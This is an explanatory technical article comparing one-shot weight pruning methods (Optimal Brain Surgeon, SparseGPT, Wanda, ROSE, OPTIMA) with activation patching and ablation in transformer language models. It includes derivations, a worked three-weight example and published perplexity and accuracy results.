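# One-shot pruning and causal tests of which transformer components matter

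## What pruning and patching each measure

Pruning and activation patching are two ways to learn which parts of a trained neural network matter. Pruning permanently deletes parts of the network, usually to reduce its size and the compute it needs. Activation patching replaces some of the network's intermediate results during a single run, without changing the network itself, usually to find out how the network produces one particular behaviour. Patching comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain what a model does by the computations inside it. Both methods give each part a score that researchers call "importance", but the scores measure different things, so a part can score low on one and high on the other.

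### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. For each token position, a transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds its output to it. The running total is the *residual stream*. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes it as a shared memory that the layers keep updating. Much of the research uses GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide.

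Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream that enters layer $\ell$. (The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step.)

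The attention block moves information between positions. It contains several *attention heads* that run in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer, or 144 in all. At every position, a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The match between the query at one position and the key at another sets a weight between 0 and 1, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at the query's position. When a head puts a large weight on an earlier token, researchers say it "attends" to that token.

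The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's *neurons*. Heads and neurons both add to the stream, so *Weight Patching* (2026) can treat them as units of the same kind. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into *logits*, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

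All the matrices just mentioned contain *weights*, which training sets and which then stay the same for every input. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes from a given input, such as the residual stream, a head's output, or a neuron's value. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to the binary file of a compiled program. A talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares a layer's activations to the program's state. In this analogy, pruning edits the program, and patching edits its state partway through one run.

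Pruning and patching can have the same effect. Deleting every weight of a head is equivalent to setting its output to zero on all inputs, bias terms aside. There is no such equivalent if only a scattered half of the weights are deleted, because the head still produces a somewhat altered output for each input.

### Two different questions

Pruning tests which parts of a model can be removed while its outputs on general text stay nearly the same. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, distinguish structured pruning, which removes whole neurons or heads, from unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights. One-shot methods such as SparseGPT remove a chosen share of the weights in a single pass, without retraining. Researchers usually then measure the model's perplexity, which is higher when it predicts text worse,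 and its accuracy on standard benchmarks. Perplexity averages over many varied predictions, so pruning can badly damage a behaviour that occurs in few of them without changing perplexity much.

Someone who patches a model wants to know which components carry the difference between two particular inputs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Suppose the experimenter runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but swaps in one component's activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer now changes to "Paris", that component matters for producing the answer. Barez and colleagues put the general idea into a formula. For a set of components $S$ and an input $x$, the effect is

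$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement activation, and $M$ is some measure of the output. The measure is often the *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

This measurement leaves out everything the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that prepare the model to name a country, since the model needs those equally for both prompts. A component with no patching effect may therefore be essential for completing the sentence being studied, in which case pruning it would do great harm.

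The opposite mistake is to treat removable weights as unused. Suppose a commuter's train line closes one morning, and she takes the bus and arrives at her usual time. She can do without the train, but an account of her commute would be wrong if it left out the train she usually takes. Similarly, a model whose outputs survive the removal of some weights can do without them, but it may have been using them before they were removed.

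### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

*Ablation* means replacing a component's activation to remove the information in it. The choice of replacement affects the result.

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that this value is arbitrary. Later parts of the model may rely on the component's average output as if it were a constant, so removing it can do damage unrelated to the behaviour under study. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, offers zero ablation for cases where no second prompt is available, with a warning that it pushes the model outside its normal range of activations.

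Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of texts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of texts determines what is lost. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name occurs twice, but they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which is part of what the model needs for the task. They also took a separate average for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information.

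Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation from one other input. This is the same operation as patching from an altered, or "corrupted", prompt into the original, or "clean", one. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer methods with a second prompt, partly because the replacement is a value the model really produces and because the experimenter can choose which fact to change.

These interventions test whether a component is *necessary* or *sufficient* for a behaviour. A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. To test this, an experimenter overwrites the component's activation in the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. A component is sufficient if it brings about the behaviour by itself. To test this, the experimenter copies its clean activation into the corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns.

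A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a small imaginary circuit. Suppose that the output is right only if components A and B are both right. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary. Restoring only one in a corrupted run does not bring the behaviour back, so neither is sufficient. Now suppose instead that A or B alone is enough. Restoring one then brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works. An experimenter who removed components one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, and a pruning method could safely delete either one as long as it kept the other.

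A component that is sufficient in this sense may still depend on other components. In another invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then uses the combination to predict "Prize". Copying the neuron's clean value into a corrupted run is enough to restore "Prize", but the neuron could not have computed that value without the head. To test a whole group of components more strictly, researchers ablate everything outside the group and check whether the behaviour remains.

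Such a group is called a *circuit*. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and define a circuit as the part of the graph responsible for some behaviour. A *mechanism* is the computation that the intact model performs when it produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues call a circuit a possible description of a mechanism. The description can be wrong, because a set of components might give the right outputs once everything else is ablated even though the intact model computes its answer differently.

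### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John the subject (S). John's name occurs twice, at positions that Wang and colleagues label S1 and S2, and the model makes its prediction at the last token, labelled END. One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

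GPT-2 small does this well, although its score depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues tested it across 100,000 sentences generated from templates. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the mean difference was 3.56. The right name's average probability was only 49%, since much of the remaining probability went to tokens other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, perhaps because it used a stricter criterion than ranking the right name above the wrong one.

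Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes to explain the behaviour. They worked backwards from the logits, looking at each step for the heads that fed the ones they had already found. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the proposed circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
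| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the subject's name to the token just after S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At S2, use that copied information to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At END, steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At END, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
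| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as 1.1% of the model, counting pairs of a head and a token position. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%.

The evidence is better for some classes than for others. Wang and colleagues studied the name movers closely but lacked time for several checks on the duplicate token and induction heads. They chose the eight members of the backup class using a 2% effect threshold that they call arbitrary, and only four of the eight closely resemble name movers.

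The circuit also contains no MLPs. Wang and colleagues left these running throughout, and the task depends on them. Ablating the first MLP makes the model prefer the wrong name, as does ablating all the later ones together, though ablating any one of the later MLPs does little. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads route the names, but it doesn't show which MLP weights a pruning method could remove without harming the task.

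The name movers are an example of parts that are replaceable but still in use. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so judged by the output alone, they are nearly dispensable. In the unaltered model, though, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name, and they are specialised for copying. In a test that simulated full attention to a name, each head placed that name among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

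Part of the compensation came from the backup heads, and part from the negative name movers, which reduced support for the right answer less once the name movers were removed. One of them, head 10.7, even began to increase support for it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so encourages the model to work without some of them.

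## How SparseGPT chooses and removes weights

SparseGPT prunes a trained model one weight matrix at a time. In each matrix, it deletes the weights whose removal it can best offset by adjusting the remaining weights, and it makes those adjustments. The idea is about thirty years older than SparseGPT, and its inventors worked with networks of at most about 10,000 parameters.

### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

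The simplest way to prune a network is to delete the weights closest to zero, which researchers call magnitude pruning. This goes wrong when a small weight multiplies a large input. Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed ranking weights by *saliency* instead, meaning the increase in training error that deleting a weight would cause. Measuring this directly would require a new pass over the training data for each weight, so they estimated it from the curvature of the error. Their saliency for the weight $u_k$ is

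$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\, h_{kk}\, u_k^2,$$

where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. A weight can be small and still have a high saliency if the error curves sharply in its direction.

The formula assumes that training has converged, so the slope of the error is zero, and that the error is roughly quadratic near that point. It also ignores interactions between weights, so the predicted increase in error from deleting several weights is the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. Le Cun and colleagues tested this on a network with 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits. The summed saliencies predicted the true error well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that the error rose faster than predicted, partly because the ignored interactions had begun to matter.

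Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found strong interactions in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, therefore uses the full matrix of second derivatives, known as the *Hessian* and written $H$. It also lets the remaining weights move when one is deleted. To delete weight $q$, one looks for the change $\delta w$ to all the weights that increases the error least while bringing $w_q$ to zero:

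$$\min_{\delta w}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta w^\top H\, \delta w \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta w_q = -w_q.$$

A Lagrange multiplier solves this in two lines. Setting the derivative to zero shows that $\delta w$ must be a multiple of column $q$ of $H^{-1}$, and the constraint then determines which multiple. The result is

$$\delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\, H^{-1}_{:,q}, \qquad L_q = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{w_q^2}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}},$$

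where $L_q$ is the increase in error that remains after the best possible adjustment.

Hassibi and Stork trained a network of nine weights on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Even in this small network, magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each picked a different weight to delete. After deletion by magnitude pruning or Optimal Brain Damage, retraining could not bring the error back to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon also adjusted the remaining weights, which brought the error to zero without retraining.

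Hassibi and Stork also describe a case with two weights in which Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes weight 1 and enlarges weight 2, while magnitude pruning deletes weight 2 and retraining then enlarges weight 1. The two pruned networks may differ little in error, but they keep different weights. Someone who examined only one of them to learn what the original network used would draw the wrong conclusion, because the original had both weights.

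### The problem for a single weight matrix

A Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so nobody can store the full Hessian of a model with billions of them. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, follow earlier work in splitting the task into one problem per weight matrix. (Papers on pruning call each such matrix a "layer", so a transformer layer in the usual sense contains several.) For a matrix $W$ with inputs $X$, the aim is to find a mask $M$ and new weights $\widehat W$ that minimise the reconstruction error

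$$\big\| WX - (M \odot \widehat W)X \big\|_2^2 .$$

Each column of $X$ holds the matrix's input at one token of the calibration text. The mask has a 0 for each deleted weight and a 1 for each remaining weight, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. $WX$ is the original output on the calibration text, and the second term is the output after pruning.

This objective is much narrower than Hassibi and Stork's. They estimated how a deletion would affect the network's training error, whereas the reconstruction error measures only how far one matrix's output has moved. Frantar and Alistarh use no gradients from the model's predictions, so a change in an output that strongly affects the next token counts no more than an equally large change in one that later layers do not use. The advantage is that the reconstruction error is exactly quadratic in the weights, while the training error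 of a whole network is only approximately so.

Choosing the mask and the new weights together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The mask is the hard part because there are too many options to check and the error from deleting one weight depends on which others are deleted. One row of 768 weights, the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream, has more than $10^{229}$ possible masks at 50% sparsity. Once the mask is fixed, the ordinary least-squares formula gives the best values for the remaining weights.

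SparseGPT therefore uses the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas to build a good mask step by step. Each row of $W$ produces one number of the output, so the rows can be treated separately. For a row $w$, let $H = XX^\top$. The error from deleting weight $m$, and the update that compensates for it, are

$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}, \qquad \delta_m = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\, H^{-1}_{:,m}.$$

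(The factor of ½ is gone because the true Hessian of the squared error is $2XX^\top$.) A diagonal entry $H_{mm}$ is the sum of the squared values of input $m$ over the calibration text. An off-diagonal entry $H_{mk}$ is large when inputs $m$ and $k$ tend to be large together. The reciprocal $1/[H^{-1}]_{mm}$ is the squared error of the best prediction of input $m$ from a weighted sum of the other inputs. The deletion error is the squared weight times this prediction error.

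### A row of three weights

Take a row with weights $w = (1.0,\ 1.2,\ 3.0)$ and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 & 0 \\ 9 & 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 10/19 & -9/19 & 0 \\ -9/19 & 10/19 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two inputs are large and nearly always move together. The third is small and unrelated to them.

Deleting the first weight and changing nothing else costs $w_1^2 H_{11} = 1 \times 10 = 10$. With compensation it costs $1/(10/19) = 1.9$. The update is

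$$\delta_1 = -\frac{1}{10/19}\,\Big(\tfrac{10}{19},\ -\tfrac{9}{19},\ 0\Big) = (-1,\ +0.9,\ 0),$$

which leaves the row at $(0,\ 2.1,\ 3.0)$. The second weight has risen from 1.2 to 2.1 because its input can stand in for most of the first one. Here are the costs for all three weights.

| Weight | Value | Cost if nothing else changes | Cost if the others adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 10 | 1.9 |
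| Second | 1.2 | 14.4 | 2.7 |
| Third | 3.0 | 9 | 9 |

Removing the third weight adds the least error in the column without compensation, even though it is the largest of the three, while removing the first adds the least in the column with compensation. *Thanos* (Ilin and Richtarik, 2025), which introduces another pruning method, shows that the formula gives the uncompensated error if $H$ is treated as diagonal, and that Wanda, a faster method that never updates the surviving weights, ranks weights by this error.

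The first weight scores low even though it contributes heavily to the original row's output. Its contribution has a total squared size of 10, compared with 9 for the third weight. The low score means only that the first weight is *replaceable*, and an idle weight would also score low.

How replaceable a weight is also depends on which other weights remain. Deleting only the first weight adds an error of 1.9, and deleting only the second adds 2.7, because in each case the other weight can compensate. Deleting both adds 46, far more than the sum of 4.6. After the first deletion, the second weight is adjusted to 2.1 to compensate, so deleting it as well adds $2.1^2 \times 10 = 44.1$.

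The name movers of GPT-2 small are replaceable in a similar way, but there the model compensated with its weights unchanged, while SparseGPT compensates by editing a weight that it keeps. Applying SparseGPT's mask to the original row without this update would give an error of 10 rather than 1.9. The pruned row has a second weight of 2.1, which does what two weights did in the original row.

### Why the rows share their inverses

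The formulas handle one deletion. To delete many weights from a row, one could apply them repeatedly, each time using the inverse Hessian of the remaining weights. Frantar and Alistarh note that, for a fixed mask, this gives the same answer as solving the least-squares problem all at once. But it takes a lot of computation. All rows start with the same $H$, since it depends only on the inputs, but different rows lose different weights and soon need different inverses. One can't get these by inverting $H$ once and cutting out the relevant part, because the inverse of a submatrix is not the same as the submatrix of the inverse. For a square matrix of width $d$, each inversion takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, so $d$ rows take on the order of $d^4$.

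SparseGPT avoids this by restricting which weights can compensate for a deletion. It processes the columns from left to right in every row. When it deletes a weight in column $j$, it adjusts only weights to the right of that column. Weights in columns it has already processed stay fixed, whether or not they were pruned. The set of weights that can still change is therefore $U_j = \{j, j+1, \dots, d\}$ in every row, so all rows can share one sequence of $d$ inverses.

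Each inverse in the sequence also follows cheaply from the one before. If $B$ is the inverse for $U_j$, one step of Gaussian elimination removes column $j$:

$$(H_{U_{j+1}})^{-1} = \Big( B - \frac{1}{B_{11}}\, B_{:,1} B_{1,:} \Big)_{2:,\,2:}$$

Each step takes about $d^2$ operations, so the sequence of $d$ steps takes about $d^3$. Updating the weights also takes about $d^3$, since each of $d$ columns may require changing up to $d$ weights in each of $d$ rows. The total falls from about $d^4$ to $d^3$. For a matrix 768 wide, that means roughly 768 times fewer operations, and the reduction is greater for larger models. *A Tighter Complexity Analysis of SparseGPT* (Li et al., 2024) later lowered the theoretical bound to about $d^{2.53}$ by using the fastest known algorithms for matrix multiplication.

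However, compensation becomes less effective as the algorithm moves right. After removing a weight in the first column, the algorithm can adjust the rest of the row, but after removing one in the last column, it has no weights left to adjust. To measure the effect, Frantar and Alistarh compared SparseGPT with an exact solution for the same masks, using a model with 2.7 billion parameters at 50% sparsity. SparseGPT's reconstruction error was on average about 20% higher in the first half of the model, and noticeably higher than that for some of the early attention output matrices, which write the heads' results back into the residual stream.

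### The procedure from start to finish

To prune a model to a sparsity of $p$%, one works as follows.

1. Run the calibration data through the first transformer layer and accumulate $H = XX^\top$ for each weight matrix in it. Frantar and Alistarh use 128 segments of 2,048 tokens each, drawn at random from C4, a large collection of web text.
2. Add a small constant to every diagonal entry of $H$. This *damping* ensures that the matrix has an inverse, which it otherwise might not (for instance, if one input is always an exact multiple of another). Frantar and Alistarh use 1% of the average diagonal entry.
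3. Compute the inverse and the factor of it that holds the whole sequence of later inverses.
4. Take the first 128 columns, compute the deletion error of every weight in them, and mark the lowest $p$% for deletion.
5. Go through these columns from left to right. At each marked weight, update the weights to its right in the same row, then set the marked weight to zero.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the next 128 columns, using the updated weights, until the matrix is finished.
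7. After pruning every matrix in the layer, run the calibration data through the pruned layer. Use its outputs as the inputs to the next layer, and start again.

Frantar and Alistarh prune the matrices inside the transformer layers but not the embeddings or the final output matrix. Pruning a model with 175 billion parameters takes about four hours on one GPU, and at 50% sparsity the model's perplexity hardly changes.

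Damping needs little tuning, since values from 0.1% to 10% gave similar results on the 2.7-billion-parameter model. Working code has to handle separately any input that equals zero at every calibration token. The weights on such an input don't affect the layer's output on the calibration text, and LLM Compressor, a software library that includes SparseGPT, deletes them all before computing any inverse.

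SparseGPT chooses the mask in blocks of 128 columns, a compromise between choosing it one column at a time and choosing it all at once. If it went one column at a time, it would have to remove the same share of weights from every column. Large language models have a few inputs that are far more sensitive than the rest, and at 50% sparsity it would have to remove half of the weights for those inputs too. The score within each column would also depend only on the size of the weights, because $[H^{-1}]_{jj}$ is the same for every row. If it chose the whole mask at once, it would do so before any update had changed a weight. Both extremes performed clearly worse in Frantar and Alistarh's tests, and many block sizes in between worked about equally well.

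The same step can produce the *2:4 pattern*, in which exactly two of every four consecutive weights in a row are zero. Some NVIDIA GPUs can multiply matrices with this pattern faster. To produce it, SparseGPT sets the block to four columns and removes the two weights in each row of the block whose removal adds the least error.

Step 7 makes the scores in later layers depend on how earlier layers were pruned. The matrix $X$ for layer 10 comes from a model whose first nine layers are already sparse. SparseGPT adjusts each matrix to match the output its original weights would give on these slightly wrong inputs, so the objective does not correct for errors introduced by earlier layers.

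### The squared diagonal in the pseudocode

The derivation scores a weight by $w_c^2/[H^{-1}]_{cc}$, but the published pseudocode uses $w_c^2/[H^{-1}]_{cc}^2$, a difference that looks like a mistake.

The explanation is in step 3. Rather than compute the inverses one after another, SparseGPT takes the Cholesky factor of $H^{-1}$. This is the lower triangular matrix $L$ for which $H^{-1} = LL^\top$. Su and Wang (2026), in *ROSE*, give a proof that the part of $L$ from row and column $j$ onward yields the inverse for $U_j$:

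$$(H_{U_j})^{-1} = L_{j:,\,j:}\; L_{j:,\,j:}^\top .$$

Since $L$ is triangular, the top left entry of this product is $L_{jj}^2$. This is the denominator of the score for column $j$, so one factorisation gives every denominator in advance. The pseudocode then reuses the symbol $H^{-1}$ for the transposed factor, whose diagonal entries are the square roots of these denominators. Squaring them in the score restores the original formula. In the update, one factor of $L_{jj}$ cancels, so the pseudocode divides by the unsquared entry.

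The three-weight example confirms this. The diagonal of $L$ is about $(0.725,\ 0.316,\ 1)$, with squares $(0.526,\ 0.1,\ 1)$. The first square is $10/19$, as before. The second is 0.1 rather than $10/19$ because the algorithm can no longer change the first column when it reaches the second.

### How the order of the columns changes the scores

With the first column frozen, the second weight's score is $1.2^2/0.1 = 14.4$ instead of 2.7, because the only weight still free to compensate for its deletion is the third, whose input is unrelated. SparseGPT's scores for the row are 1.9, 14.4 and 9, so it deletes the first weight.

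Now suppose we swap the row's first two columns, along with the matching inputs. The outputs stay the same, but the weight of 1.2 now comes first and scores 2.7, while the weight of 1.0 comes second and scores 10. SparseGPT therefore deletes the weight of 1.2, a different weight from before, even though only the numbering of the inputs has changed. A SparseGPT score describes a weight at one point in a particular pass, not a fixed property of the weight.

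Frantar and Alistarh keep the columns in their original order, reasoning that input features usually have no meaningful order. Su and Wang found matrices for which this is a poor choice. In the attention output matrix of the first layer of LLaMA2-7B, large weights cluster in groups of neighbouring columns. SparseGPT reaches the most concentrated group late, when few weights are left to compensate, and the reconstruction error jumps. Su and Wang moved that group to different places in the order, and the earlier it came, the lower the final error.

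Su and Wang saw this pattern only in attention output matrices. The input to such a matrix is the outputs of the heads laid side by side, so neighbouring columns tend to belong to the same head. Differences between heads may produce the clusters, though Su and Wang don't test this. The same differences might also explain why SparseGPT's approximation did worst on some of these matrices in Frantar and Alistarh's comparison.

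ROSE, the method that Su and Wang built on this finding, sorts the columns before SparseGPT starts, because the Cholesky factor is valid for only one order. It roughly estimates which weights SparseGPT will delete, using Wanda's score on the original weights. This estimate is reasonable because more than 80% of the weights change by less than 30% during pruning. For each block of 128 columns, ROSE adds up the scores of the weights likely to be deleted to get the block's estimated loss. It puts the blocks with the largest estimated loss first and sorts the columns inside each block the same way. After pruning, it puts the columns back in their original places. ROSE reorders a matrix only if the gap between the largest and smallest block losses exceeds half of their mean, which is true of the attention output matrices but mostly not of the others.

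On the attention output matrix of LLaMA2-7B's second layer, reordering cut the relative reconstruction error from 0.088 to 0.072 at 70% sparsity, and from 0.237 to 0.181 at 90%. Sorting in the opposite direction raised the error, which is good evidence that the order itself caused the improvement. Reordering only slightly increased the time to prune the whole model, from 4.76 to 5.15 minutes.

The effect on whole models is less impressive. These are Su and Wang's perplexities on WikiText, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles.

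| Model (unpruned perplexity) | Sparsity | SparseGPT | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B (6.14) | 60% | 15.23 | 15.50 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 70% | 40.48 | 40.29 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 80% | 203.45 | 172.14 |
| Mistral-7B (5.32) | 60% | 9.37 | 9.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 70% | 21.48 | 20.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 80% | 78.69 | 78.96 |

ROSE's only large improvement is on a model that pruning had already ruined. At 60% sparsity, plain SparseGPT also scored higher than ROSE on average across seven common-sense benchmarks, by 1.1 points on LLaMA3-8B and 0.8 on Mistral-7B. ROSE gives strong evidence that processing order affects the error in individual matrices, but weak evidence that reordering helps much at sparsity levels where the model still works.

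### Solving the reconstruction exactly

Another remedy is to leave the mask unchanged and redo the compensation without the left-to-right restriction. Suppose the mask for the three-weight row keeps the first weight and deletes the second. SparseGPT has already frozen the first weight when it deletes the second, so the error is 14.4. If the first weight could still change, it would rise from 1.0 to 2.08, and the error would drop to 2.7.

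Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMA*, do this for entire models. With the mask fixed, the best change $\Delta w$ to a row solves

$$\min_{\Delta w}\ \Delta w^\top H\, \Delta w \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta w_i = -w_i \ \text{ for every deleted weight } i.$$

This is Hassibi and Stork's problem with many deletions instead of one. The rows share the same $H$ and differ only in their constraints, so OPTIMA can solve thousands of them in parallel on a GPU. It uses an iterative method that multiplies by $H$ and never inverts it. If too few rows in a matrix converge, OPTIMA discards the solution and uses the original weights with the masked ones set to zero. It then keeps the result only if its reconstruction error is lower than that of the weights it started from. The solution is optimal for the given mask and calibration data, but a different mask might be better, and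 finding the best one is NP-hard.

Mozaffari and colleagues applied OPTIMA to masks from Wanda, SparseGPT, Thanos and one other method, on LLaMA and Gemma models. Average accuracy over six benchmarks improved in 40 of 49 combinations of model, mask and sparsity. The mean gain was 0.61 percentage points at 50% sparsity, 1.01 points at 60%, and 0.56 points with the 2:4 pattern, which they applied only to the MLPs.

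OPTIMA's largest gain, 3.97 points, came from a Wanda mask, where no earlier step had adjusted the surviving weights. SparseGPT already does much of this compensation, so there is less to recover. On its masks at 50% sparsity, the gains across five models ranged from zero to 1.2 points. OPTIMA took 40 hours on one GPU for a model with 8 billion parameters, while computing SparseGPT masks took between one and about five minutes for each model in the study. Exact solutions can be computed faster. Mozaffari and colleagues cite an earlier solver by Boža that takes about 14 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, and OPTIMA beat it by at most 0.15 points on the same masks.

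OPTIMA never increases the reconstruction error of any matrix, but it sometimes makes the model perform worse, so reducing this error does not always improve the model. On SparseGPT's masks at 50% sparsity, perplexity rose slightly for LLaMA 3.1 8B, LLaMA 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, although benchmark accuracy held steady or improved. On Qwen 2.5 7B with the 2:4 pattern, accuracy fell by about three points for all three mask methods that Mozaffari and colleagues tried.

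## Choosing an importance score, calibration data and sparsity level

Most one-shot pruning methods use one of three importance scores. Magnitude pruning ranks weights by size alone. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input. SparseGPT also accounts for how well the other inputs could replace that input.

### From SparseGPT's score to Wanda's

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda as a cheaper alternative to SparseGPT. The weight $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and its score is

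$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2,$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of input $j$ over the calibration text. Wanda sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero and leaves the others as they were.

This score follows from SparseGPT's, which is $W_{ij}^2/[H^{-1}]_{jj}$. Leave out the damping and set every off-diagonal entry of $H$ to zero, as if no two inputs ever moved together. To invert a diagonal matrix, one only has to take the reciprocal of each diagonal entry, so

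$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{W_{ij}^2}{1/H_{jj}} \;=\; W_{ij}^2\,\|X_j\|_2^2 \;=\; S_{ij}^2 .$$

A score and its square rank the weights identically, because squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order. Optimal Brain Damage also ignored the Hessian's off-diagonal entries, and Sun and colleagues compare Wanda to applying that method to each output separately. Wanda doesn't need to invert the Hessian, so it scored LLaMA-7B in 0.54 seconds, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT. These times exclude the run over the calibration text that both methods require.

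Here is what each score does to the row from the previous section, with weights 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0.

| Score | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Deletes | Error added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | First | 10 |
| Wanda | 3.16 | 3.79 | 3.0 | Third | 9 |
| SparseGPT | 1.9 | 14.4 | 9 | First | 1.9, after compensation |

Magnitude pruning and SparseGPT both delete the first of the three weights. Magnitude pruning deletes it because it is the smallest, and SparseGPT deletes it because another input can replace that weight's input. Wanda deletes the third weight because it scores each weight as if the others will stay unchanged.

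Wanda can misjudge the effect of deleting a group of weights. Its scores imply that deleting the first two weights together adds an error of 10 + 14.4 = 24.4. The actual figure without compensation is 46, because the two contributions usually have the same sign. If the second weight were −1.2, Wanda's scores would be the same, but the contributions would nearly cancel and deleting both weights would add only 2.8.

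### Very large inputs and comparison groups

Magnitude pruning works badly on language models because it ignores the inputs that each weight multiplies, which differ greatly in size. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, in models with more than about 6 billion parameters, a few positions in the hidden vectors hold values around 100 times larger than the rest. Setting those values to zero badly damages the model's predictions.

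The result also depends on the *comparison group*, the set of weights whose scores are ranked against each other. If the group is a whole matrix, some rows and columns can lose far more weights than others. Wanda compares weights only within a row, so every output loses the same share of its weights. SparseGPT compares them within blocks of 128 columns. Sun and colleagues tried all three scores with several groupings on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, without updating the surviving weights. These are the perplexities on WikiText.

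| Score | Whole matrix | 128 columns | One row | One column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 16.82 | 13.41 | 8.86 |
| SparseGPT | 7.91 | 8.02 | 7.41 | 8.86 |
| Wanda | 7.95 | 8.12 | 7.26 | 8.86 |

The last column is the same for all three scores because each score ranks the weights for a given input by size alone. Grouping weights by input closes more than four-fifths of the gap between magnitude pruning and Wanda's best result. Much of the damage from magnitude pruning therefore seems to come from removing most of the weights from some inputs, and less from ranking weights wrongly within an input.

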